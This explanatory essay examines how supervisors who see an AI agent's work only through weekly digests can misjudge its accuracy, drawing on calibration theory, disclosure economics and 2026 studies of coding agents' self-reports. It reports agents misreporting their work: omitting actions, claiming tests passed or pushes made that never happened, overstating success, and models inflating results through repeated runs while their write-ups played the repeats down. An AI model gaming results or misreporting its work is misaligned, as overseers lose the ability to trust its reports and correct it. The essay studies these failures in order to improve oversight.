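# Keeping a human supervisor calibrated when they see an AI agent's work only in periodic summaries

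## The supervisor who only reads reports

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a goal. It works out the steps, then carries them out with software tools that let it run code, edit files or send messages. A person usually remains responsible for what the agent does, and can approve each action in advance, watch the agent while it works, or inspect the finished product. Some supervisors instead see none of the work and read only a daily or weekly summary of it. Engineers and psychologists have been studying people who supervise autopilots and industrial plants since the 1970s, but those people generally had instruments to watch. Someone who reads only summaries has much less information, and it isn't obvious that they can tell how often the agent is right.

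For example, an agent might handle a company's supplier invoices, about a thousand a week. It matches each invoice to an order, writes to the supplier if something looks off, and books the payment. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, records every command and message in an action log as it happens. When the agent finishes an invoice, it writes a self-report, a short message describing what it did. On Friday the agent, or another program, condenses the week into a digest of a page or two. The accounts manager reads the digest on Monday and decides whether to leave things as they are, raise the agent's payment limit, or take some kinds of invoice away from it.

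The manager could in principle read the action logs instead, but nobody is going to read a thousand of them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five cooperating agents that had to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the record ran to 7,230 words. Logs vary a lot in length, but a hundred of that size would total over 700,000 words, which is more than a working week of reading at an ordinary pace.

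### How common this is

Most of the 2026 research on supervising agents concerns programmers, who have more access than the accounts manager because they can always open the code. In these studies, many programmers let the agent run unwatched at least some of the time, even though they could follow it live.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely monitored it in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning. They talked most about reviewing the work afterwards, and they had found ways to shorten that review. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed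 the agent's closing summary of its changes. When they lacked the knowledge to judge the work, they tended to defer to the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Most of these shortcuts replace the work with a description of it or a proxy for it, as a digest does. The sample is narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the tasks were small. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring seemed dispensable because of the small tasks, since the agent finished quickly and the result was easy to look over. An agent handling a week of invoices doesn't finish quickly, and its results aren't easy to look over.

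During longer tasks, some people leave the agent running and do something else. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with their usual coding agents and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised them. The researchers started from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older model of how people supervise machines, in which the supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. The developers' diagrams needed an extra stage, "Wait", in which the agent runs and the person does something else (one participant mentioned YouTube). In Reddit discussions that the researchers also analysed, some developers described leaving agents to run for days, and some handed the review to other agents.

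*Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest figures on oversight. It surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the oversight questions and could pick several answers. Of these, 69.2% said they stay involved while the agent works and interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary. But 52.3% said they check the result after the agent finishes, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures for inattention may well be higher.

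Products are moving the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that its coding agent would stop asking most users to approve each action and would use an automated check instead. Users had been approving 97% of the requests. One customer the company cites runs research agents overnight and has finished work ready for review by morning. The vendor chose this example, but it is close to supervision by daily summary, except that an engineer still looks at the work itself.

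### Right on average, wrong where it matters

A supervisor is calibrated when their estimate of the agent's accuracy matches its true accuracy, both overall and for each kind of task. Matching it for each kind of task is harder. Suppose the accounts manager correctly believes that the agent gets 95% of invoices right. Nine hundred of the week's thousand invoices are routine, and the agent gets 99% of those right. The other hundred are unusual (a foreign currency, a disputed delivery, a supplier who has changed bank), and it gets only 60% of those right.

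| Kind of invoice | Number | True accuracy | Actual errors | Errors the manager expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 99% | 9 | 45 |
| Unusual | 100 | 60% | 40 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 95.1% | 49 | 50 |

The manager's error total is off by only one, but the manager doesn't know that four fifths of the errors are in the unusual invoices, which make up a tenth of all invoices. If they have time to check 50 invoices, they will find two or three errors by spreading the checks evenly, or about 20 by checking only unusual invoices.

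The average also depends on the mix of invoices. If the manager, reassured by 95%, sends the agent more of the difficult work until half of its invoices are unusual, overall accuracy drops to about 80% even though the agent hasn't changed. People do seem to behave like this. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's usage data, listed more ambitious tasks and growing trust among experienced users as likely reasons why coding agents are working more autonomously.

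*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. It uses "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and adds two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When it is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The accounts manager's trust is well calibrated overall but has almost no functional specificity. Specificity over time also matters, because an agent's maker can replace the underlying model midweek, and a digest that averages over the week will obscure the change.

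A later review, *Trusting Automation*, objects to calibration as the goal. It argues that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which person and machine respond to each other, and should judge the outcome by how well the whole system cooperates and recovers. The objection has some merit, since a manager who can ask the agent questions or change what the digest contains is better off than one who has a good estimate of the agent's reliability but no way to update it. Still, whoever sets the payment limit on Monday needs an estimate of how often the agent is right.

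### Trust, reliance and the two ways to get them wrong

Trust is what the supervisor believes about the agent, and reliance is what the supervisor lets it do unchecked. Lee and See similarly treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they stress that other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance, such as workload, lack of time and the effort of switching the machine on. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the code. The deadline made that developer rely more on the agent, even though they had learned nothing new about it. The same developer also distinguished trusting the tool from believing its reports: "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

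How often a manager checks an agent's work is poor evidence of how good the manager thinks the agent is. A manager who never opens an invoice may think the agent is excellent, or may just be busy.

Lee and See sort the possible grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. Lee and See cite research on trust between people in which trust based on only one ground tends to be volatile, while trust based on several holds up better.

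A digest mostly reports performance, as counts and outcomes, and can hide a flawed process. Passi and Singh describe an example from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks and reads their outputs and logs afterwards, without watching them work. One task asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. The agent's answer fell within the permitted tolerance. Only when the researchers went through its procedure did they find that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. A digest would have listed the task as a success, although the same method could have given a badly wrong answer on another batch of flies. To see that risk, a supervisor would have needed to know how the agent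 reached its answer.

An agent's purpose is easier to look up, because it depends on what the maker designed the agent for, not on what happened this week. But it is easy to forget once the agent has been running for a while. An agent bought to match invoices may gradually start settling disputes with suppliers, and a page of good results gives the manager no reason to ask whether anyone intended that.

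In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named the two kinds of failure misuse and disuse, terms researchers still use. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that the person fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

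For someone who reads digests, misuse lets harm through. The company pays the wrong supplier, for example, and nobody notices until the supplier calls. The manager, who was formally in charge, is likely to be blamed. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent damage. Disuse is harder to notice because no incident records the loss. The manager redoes work that was fine, or takes a whole category of invoices away from an agent that was handling it well. A miscalibrated manager can easily do both at once. In the example above, the manager expects five times too many errors among routine invoices and an eighth of the true number among unusual ones, so they will waste checks on the routine invoices and let the unusual ones through unchecked.

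### What the reader of digests is missing

Judging by Anthropic's figure, people who approve actions one by one say yes nearly every time, so this manager should not be compared with an ideal overseer who studies every action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation wears down the skills that oversight needs, and that people watching an agent live face more material than they can follow. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that less supervision does not remove the work of checking. Someone has to set the agent's authority before it starts, the system has to keep evidence while it runs, and someone has to validate the result. On that view, supervisors should focus on steps that are hard to reverse or that affect other people, rather than watch constantly.

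Even an inattentive approver, though, is present when things go wrong, unlike a reader of digests. They see the agent ask for permission to delete the wrong folder, or make no progress for twenty minutes, and they get a sense of which kinds of task give it trouble. In the user study in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who thought a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than did participants who had experienced it. Experience may teach people to spot a failure, but the result is only suggestive, because people may also be more likely to know they have experienced a failure if it was conspicuous. The accounts manager experiences the agent's work only through digests. Among the respondents of Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they pay less attention after an agent has performed reliably several times. The manager can judge reliability only by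 whether several digests in a row looked free of problems, so they could become just as complacent on weaker evidence.

The manager also can't choose where to look. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed chose what to skim, and an odd function name or an unusually long run could make them stop and dig. In a digest, someone or something else has already made that choice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* describes the risk as compression: the agent has taken many steps and accessed several data sources, and a reader of the concise result may never learn which step was decisive. By the time the manager reads the digest on Monday, it may also be too late to undo that step.

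If the agent writes the summary, the manager is judging the agent on evidence that the agent supplied. Agents' accounts of their own work contain gaps and errors, which researchers have begun to measure. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 62.6% doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed to take. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees guessed that an agent is wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time, and added that it sounds equally confident throughout, "so you don't get to know". Passi and Singh call an agent's account of its own conduct a poor substitute for an audit. Having a separate program write the summary helps only if that program works from the action log. If it condenses the agent's self-reports, the manager is still relying on the agent's own account.

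## What a digest can and cannot show about accuracy

Every line of a digest can be true and still leave the supervisor badly wrong about the agent. Suppose an online shop's agent handles 200 refund requests a week, and the support manager sees only a Monday digest, which reads "200 handled, 4 errors found and corrected". Even if that line is accurate, the manager could easily infer an error rate of 2%, which is correct only if the agent made no other errors.

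### Two error rates, one digest

The number of errors reported in the digest depends on the error rate, e, which is the share of requests the agent gets wrong, and the disclosure rate, d, which is the share of those errors that appear in the digest. The chance that a given request is reported as an error is e × d, so the expected number of reported errors over 200 requests is 200 × e × d.

Very different agents can produce the same number:

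| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 10% | 2% |
| Errors in a week | 20 | 4 |
| Disclosure rate (d) | 20% | 100% |
| Errors in the digest | 4 | 4 |
| Errors missing from the digest | 16 | 0 |

These are averages, and in a real week the digest might list two errors or seven, but this variation doesn't help the manager tell world A from world B. If errors and disclosures happen independently from one request to the next, each request has a 2% chance of appearing as an error in either world. Any given number of reported errors in a week is therefore equally probable in both. To revise beliefs by Bayes' rule, the manager multiplies the odds between the two worlds by the ratio of those probabilities. That ratio is 1 every week, so a manager who starts out thinking the worlds equally likely should still think so after a year of digests.

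After 50 weeks of digests, the manager has read about 10,000 requests and some 200 reported errors, and can be confident that the error rate e multiplied by the disclosure rate d is close to 2%. Since d can't exceed 100%, e must be at least about 2%, provided the reported errors really were errors. But e could be much higher. If the agent disclosed only 5% of its errors, it would be getting 40% of requests wrong. Over those 50 weeks, about 800 wrong refunds go uncorrected in world A and none in world B. To tell the two worlds apart, the manager needs evidence from outside the digest, such as a full check of some requests picked at random.

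### What a clean week is worth

Some weeks, the refund manager's digest lists no errors. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) offers a precise test of whether that should be reassuring. An observation is good news about a quality if it becomes more probable as the quality rises, and neutral if it is equally probable whatever the quality. In one of the paper's examples, a system has an unknown failure rate, and a period without failure is good news. A digest that lists no errors is weaker evidence, because it shows only that no failures were reported.

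How much weaker the evidence is depends on d, the chance that an error shows up in the digest. Suppose the manager thinks the agent is equally likely to get 1% or 5% of requests wrong. If e is the agent's error rate, the probability of a clean digest after 200 requests is (1 − e × d)²⁰⁰. The table gives this probability for both error rates, and what the manager should believe after one clean week.

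| Disclosure rate | Chance of a clean digest, 1% agent | Chance of a clean digest, 5% agent | Belief that it is the 1% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 0.004% | 99.97% |
| 20% | 67% | 13% | 83% |
| 5% | 90% | 61% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the digest reports every error, one clean week makes the manager almost certain that the agent is accurate. If it reports only 5% of errors, a clean week raises the manager's confidence from 50% to 60%. If it reports none, a clean week leaves that confidence at 50%, which makes it neutral news in Milgrom's sense, because the digest would be clean whatever the agent did.

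A manager who never thinks about d in effect assumes it is 100%. Suppose this manager is in world A and, for simplicity, that the digest lists exactly four errors every week. After one week the manager's estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5% to 5%. The interval narrows to 1.4% to 2.7% after ten weeks, and to 1.7% to 2.3% after 50 weeks. The manager grows more confident over time, but the estimate stays at 2% and all three intervals exclude the true rate of 10%.

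Digests can be even more misleading about accuracy when they report no errors. Suppose ten weekly digests cover 2,000 requests and report none. If the agent disclosed every error, this would rule out an error rate above about 0.15%. Without full disclosure, the agent could still be getting one request in ten wrong.

A manager who admits to not knowing d has a less comfortable but more accurate view. If worlds A and B seem equally likely, the expected error rate is 6%, halfway between 10% and 2%. It should stay there however many digests arrive, because digests provide evidence only about the product of e and d. With most questions of this kind, enough data eventually outweighs a person's initial beliefs, but here separating e from d requires information from another source.

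The absence of an error from a digest is informative when the error would almost certainly have been reported. If the payment software automatically adds every rejected transfer to the digest, a week with none listed is strong evidence that there weren't any. Other errors reach the digest only if somebody notices and reports them. Customers who are refunded too little will probably complain, but fewer will report being refunded too much. A digest without complaints is therefore decent evidence about underpayments but poor evidence about overpayments, and a single disclosure rate for all errors would hide this difference.

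### Why silence ought to count against the reporter

Economists have argued that gaps in a report shouldn't matter, because a sensible reader can infer what was left out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. Buyers can't look inside, but they know the seller has counted. The seller may be vague or silent, but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best by stating the true number.

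The result is known as unravelling. Sellers with full boxes disclose first, because they don't want buyers to take them for average. Sellers with slightly emptier boxes then have the same reason to disclose, and so on down. Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman withholds nothing that matters.

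In the refund case, the manager would treat every request as a possible error unless the digest included evidence that it was handled correctly. The manager would read "4 errors found and corrected" as at least four errors, with the other 196 requests in doubt. Anyone who wanted the agent to stay in use would then have a reason to supply evidence on those 196.

The argument depends on conditions that an agent's digest mostly doesn't meet. The seller has counted the apples, but an agent that has misread the refund policy doesn't know that its refunds are wrong. Its silence can then come from ignorance as easily as from concealment, and it can't report what it doesn't know, however suspicious the reader is. Milgrom's proof also requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests a version in which the amount of information can't be verified,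 but doesn't pursue it.

The ban on lying is also a stronger condition than it looks, because Grossman restricts the argument to claims that a third party can check afterwards at negligible cost. The weight of a diamond qualifies, but a doctor's claim to be the best in the world does not. "Sent a refund of $40" qualifies because a third party can check it in the action log. "The refund was correct" is closer to the doctor's claim, since checking it means reopening the case and applying the policy. Where quality is too costly to verify, Grossman turns to warranties, under which the seller pays if the product breaks down. A vendor could offer to cover its agent's wrong refunds, but it would pay only for errors that someone discovered, so an agent whose errors stayed hidden would look cheap to insure.

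Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of a salesman's many pieces of data. In the equilibrium Milgrom describes, the salesman reports the most favourable pieces that fit, and the buyer, expecting this, assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. The same reasoning applies to a one-page digest of 200 requests. If it describes five refunds in detail and the manager doesn't know how they were chosen, the safe assumption is that the other 195 requests went no better than the worst of the five.

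Finally, unravelling works because the seller anticipates the buyer's suspicion and responds to it. An agent that writes its digest from fixed instructions will write the same digest for a suspicious manager as for a trusting one, unless someone changes the instructions. So scepticism protects the manager from being fooled, but doesn't by itself make the agent disclose more.

### Whether readers notice what is missing

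There is experimental evidence on how readers treat missing information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the full disclosure that unravelling theory predicts did not occur. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least until they had received repeated feedback.

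The receivers in that game knew that someone with something to gain was choosing what they saw. A manager may not think of a digest that way, since it comes from software and looks like a set of records. The experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) is closer to the manager's situation in this respect, because a computer did the filtering and participants knew its rule.

Participants at a laboratory in Bonn had to estimate the average of six random draws from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other draws that agreed with their guess, and showed contrary ones only when necessary to make up a minimum of three. Everybody had to answer control questions about this rule before starting, and accurate estimates earned more money.

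In one round, a participant who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two other draws were missing, and both had to be below 100, or the computer would have shown them. Draws below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6, or 110. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing draw, and their median answer was 110. The median among the 74 people who had to infer the missing draws was 120.

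Enke scored each answer on a scale where 0 is the correct inference and 1 is averaging the visible numbers. Over all eight rounds, hiding the contrary draws raised the score by between 0.4 and 0.6. But among participants who followed a recognisable method, 87% either corrected fully for the missing draws or ignored them altogether, and few made a partial correction. Managers may likewise divide into those who ask what a digest leaves out and those who don't think to ask, rather than mostly discounting it somewhat too little.

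Several variations of the experiment support the idea that people didn't think of the missing draws. When the computer chose at random which draws to show, which left no bias to correct, many people still averaged only what they could see. Making the visible numbers harder to add up increased neglect of the missing ones, even though these were no harder to work out. A one-line hint to pay attention to the draws not shown cut neglect by about half. Stating in the digest how many requests nobody had rechecked might work similarly, though Enke didn't test anything so specific.

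Another group first did six extra rounds with feedback, learning the true answer after each pair, but still neglected the missing draws as much as everyone else. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that repeated feedback matters, although six rounds may be too few. Either way, the refund manager is worse off than both groups, because nobody tells the manager each Monday what the true error count was.

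The basic finding has held up fairly well. Enke repeated the main condition with 75 new participants and got a neglect score of 0.5. An earlier set of experiments, with 15 draws instead of six, had shown the same pattern. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong neglect of selection in an investment game where people could learn from other people's outcomes. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) summarises previous research as showing that receivers are too naive about undisclosed information for unravelling to succeed.

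Two other experiments resemble digests more closely, because the sender discloses something but not everything. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders decided separately whether to disclose each of several attributes. They expected that disclosing only one would make receivers more suspicious of the rest, but it didn't. A digest that gives exact figures for volume and speed but nothing on errors could likewise fail to raise a supervisor's suspicion. In *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), senders could be vague, and this misled the less sophisticated receivers. Requiring precise statements made the messages easier to interpret, but fewer senders then disclosed anything, and the silence of those who didn't misled the same kind of receiver. A team that bans phrases like "a few minor issues resolved" from its digests should check that the issues are still reported.

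*Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (Li and Schipper, 2020) reports less naive readers in a similar game, where behaviour was consistent with relatively high levels of reasoning. The paper also notes that, in theory, unravelling takes more steps of reasoning as the number of possible quality levels grows. One step is enough for a box that is either full or empty, but a week of refunds could contain anything from 0 to 200 errors and so would take more.

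None of these experiments involved an AI agent or a real supervisor, and the participants had little at stake beyond their earnings for the session. A manager who answers for the refunds may think harder. But Enke's participants knew exactly how many numbers were missing and what rule had removed them. The manager knows neither, so they can't calculate a correction even if they remember that some errors are missing.

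### Shared causes and changed agents

Even if disclosure is perfect (d = 100%), a clean digest can be weaker evidence than the number of requests suggests, because an agent's errors often share a cause. The calculations above treated the 200 requests as separate trials. Suppose instead that they fall into ten groups of 20, each covered by one rule in the refund policy, and that the agent applies each rule either always correctly or always wrongly. The clean week then contains only ten independent observations. At 95% confidence, 200 independent successes would rule out error rates above about 1.5%, while ten rule out only rates above about 26%.

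Most real cases will lie in between. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 requests provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. The manager seldom knows r, but can at least ask how many different kinds of request the week contained, since even a thousand more refunds under the same rule would add very little information.

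A shared cause of errors can also lower the disclosure rate. If the agent has misread the rule on opened packaging, it will get all those refunds wrong. Even if it reports every mistake it notices, it will probably flag none of these, because it thinks they are correct.

Old digests also lose value when the agent changes. After 50 weeks of full disclosure, the manager might have narrowed the estimated error rate to between 1.7% and 2.3%. If the vendor then replaces the underlying model, that interval describes the previous agent. One week of digests on the new model, again with four errors, gives an interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. The new model may well resemble the old one, so the old record still has some value, but how much depends on how similar the two are, which the digests don't show. New tools and new kinds of request raise the same problem. If the shop starts selling furniture, a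 year of T-shirt refunds won't show much about how the agent handles a sofa that arrives damaged.

A new model can change the disclosure rate as well as the error rate. Suppose the agent in world A gets a new model that makes as many errors as the old one but mentions 60% of them instead of 20%. The errors reported in the digest rise from four a week to 12, while the wrong refunds that stay hidden fall from 16 to eight. A manager who reads only the count would conclude that the agent had become three times worse, and might well ask for the old model back.

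## What agents' own reports leave out and get wrong

Measuring a disclosure rate requires comparing what an agent did with what it reported. The refund manager can't do that from digests, but several groups of researchers did it in 2026, mostly for coding agents, since many developers publish those agents' action logs. They studied self-reports rather than digests, but their findings still matter to the manager because a digest compiled from self-reports inherits the gaps and errors in them.

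### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, counted how many of an agent's actions its self-report mentions. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. Its logs contain 355,942 tool calls, each a single action such as opening a file or running a command. The researchers took the agent's last message in each session as its self-report, used a language model to split it into separate claims, and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They then calculated:

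omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the actions.

Much of this is unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions, and a supervisor wouldn't want a report with 59 entries. The median report made four claims. Each claim counts for one action at most, so four claims can cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, even if a claim such as "I updated the login page" accurately sums up a dozen reads and edits.

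The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. The researchers sorted actions into six types (reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks or other agents, and everything else). They gave a language model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed actions that match the log) and recall (the share of the log's actions that the list covers):

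F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The mean F1 score was 0.202, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log, and the median was 0.143. But a report's length limits this score too. If the model lists four actions for a 59-action session and gets all four right, precision is 1, recall is 0.07 and F1 is 0.13. The median is therefore about what a short, completely accurate report would get. Both measures show that reports leave out much of what the agent did, but neither distinguishes a good short report from a bad one.

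An omission matters when the missing fact would change the reader's mind about the result. The refund manager needs to know if the agent never looked up the refund policy, but not that it opened the same customer record four times.

In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, the omitted facts were of this second kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement of a recent human-designed method, once the researchers allowed for its slower training, and the method from Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to score well by chance. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate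 their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well.

Fable 5's write-up acknowledged the repeats briefly and for only part of its results, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. On this point, Owen and Bye concede that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A supervisor could check every sentence of such a report, find nothing false, and still conclude that the method was new and that it worked. The evidence shows that this can happen, but a handful of runs on one very hard task is too little to estimate how often.

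Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found almost no sign that agents' reports leave out more when a session goes badly. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. This is a rough test, because people also change code for reasons other than errors, but such a small difference gives a supervisor very little help in identifying bad sessions from thin reports.

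### Reports that drift back to the plan

Coding agents often state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used this plan as a third record, alongside the log and the report, to find out whether an agent that departs from its plan describes what it did or what it had planned to do.

They turned all three records into sequences of action types. To compare two sequences, they found the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. This is the longest common subsequence, or LCS. They then defined:

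divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ length of report − LCS(report, log) ÷ length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, then reports that it made the edit and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both steps in the report are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

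Agents often departed from their plans, with a mean divergence of 0.36. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence. The regression coefficient (b) was 0.77, so predicted repair, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.77 higher when agents abandoned the plan completely than when they followed it completely. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences reduced the coefficient only slightly, to 0.73.

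Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. When an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every planned step, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Repair can therefore be above zero only when the agent departs from the plan, whatever the agent writes. The researchers also classified plans and reports by their wording but logs by tool and command. If an agent edits a file through a shell command, the edit might count as writing in the plan and the report but as running a command in the log, which would raise both divergence and repair. So 0.77 probably overstates how strongly reports drift towards the plan.

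The drift is unlikely to be only an artefact, though, because some reports described steps that the log doesn't contain. One agent reported "All tests pass" after running only text searches over the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contains no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not infer any intent to deceive, and suggest that the agents may have believed what they reported.

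This is a problem for the developers described earlier who checked an agent's plan and then assumed the agent had followed it. If the agent's report matches the plan, they may take that as confirmation, when the agent may have described the plan rather than what it did.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

About a third of the claims in these reports were about outcomes ("the bug is fixed") rather than actions. Outcome claims matter most to a supervisor but are the hardest to check against a log, which records what the agent did, not whether it worked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion about how many claims were false, because the language model that judged them was too lenient.

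In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. The 435 were the usable reports from a random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions. One researcher checked each report against the conversation and log that preceded it, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established.

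An unfaithful claim can still be true. An agent that reports a fix as working without having tried it may turn out to be right, but its claim gives a supervisor trying to estimate accuracy little more information than a guess would.

Unfaithful claims also seem to cluster in particular reports. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and their accuracy figures imply that roughly a fifth of those claims were unfaithful. With almost six claims per report, well over half of the reports would have contained at least one unfaithful claim if such claims were scattered at random, but only 37% did. So a supervisor who finds one unfaithful claim should check the rest of that report closely.

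Yang and colleagues examined what kinds of claim go wrong using a separate set of cases, in which a user challenged something in a report and the agent then admitted the problem. They could classify 339 such claims.

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported all changes in place, but the page's own add and edit controls still had the old text boxes |
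| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had been final for over an hour before the fix existed |

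The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They also depend on what users notice. A user who opens a page and finds the old text boxes will object, but may well accept a wrong explanation of a fault. Overstated success is probably common among unfaithful claims generally, but the 69.3% figure covers only the claims that users caught and agents admitted.

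In one of these cases, almost everything in the report was true. The agent was working on a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a software project, that conflicted with the project's main version. The agent merged the changes, and 225 tests passed. It then pushed the result and reported "Done". But the pull request was tied to a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main project, so the pull request hadn't changed.

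The user noticed only because the pull request page still showed conflicts. When they asked, the agent pushed again, using the branch name it thought the pull request used, which made no difference. It eventually realized it had been pushing to the wrong copy of the project. It then pushed the merged work to the fork and checked that the pull request had updated.

A digest could have listed this task as "changes merged, 225 tests passed, pushed", and every item would have been correct. An automatic check for a push command in the log would have caught the agent that reported a push it never made, but it would have passed this task. Somebody had to compare where the work went with where the user wanted it to catch the error.

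### What comes to light only when a user objects

That error came to light because a user was there to object. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. They found 16,118 such episodes, of which 22.6% involved inaccurate self-reporting, typically an agent claiming success or completion too early.

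Agents rarely corrected themselves unprompted. In the 1,504 episodes of all kinds where the conversation shows a resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5% and spotted it unprompted in 3%. In the admitted cases that Yang and colleagues followed up, resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user.

Tang and colleagues also found that faulty code and inaccurate self-reports occurred in the same session 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. If this holds more widely, self-reports are somewhat less reliable when the work has gone wrong, which is when the supervisor most needs them. But the overlap may partly reflect how closely developers checked, since a developer who looks closely enough to find faulty code is also more likely to catch a false report about it.

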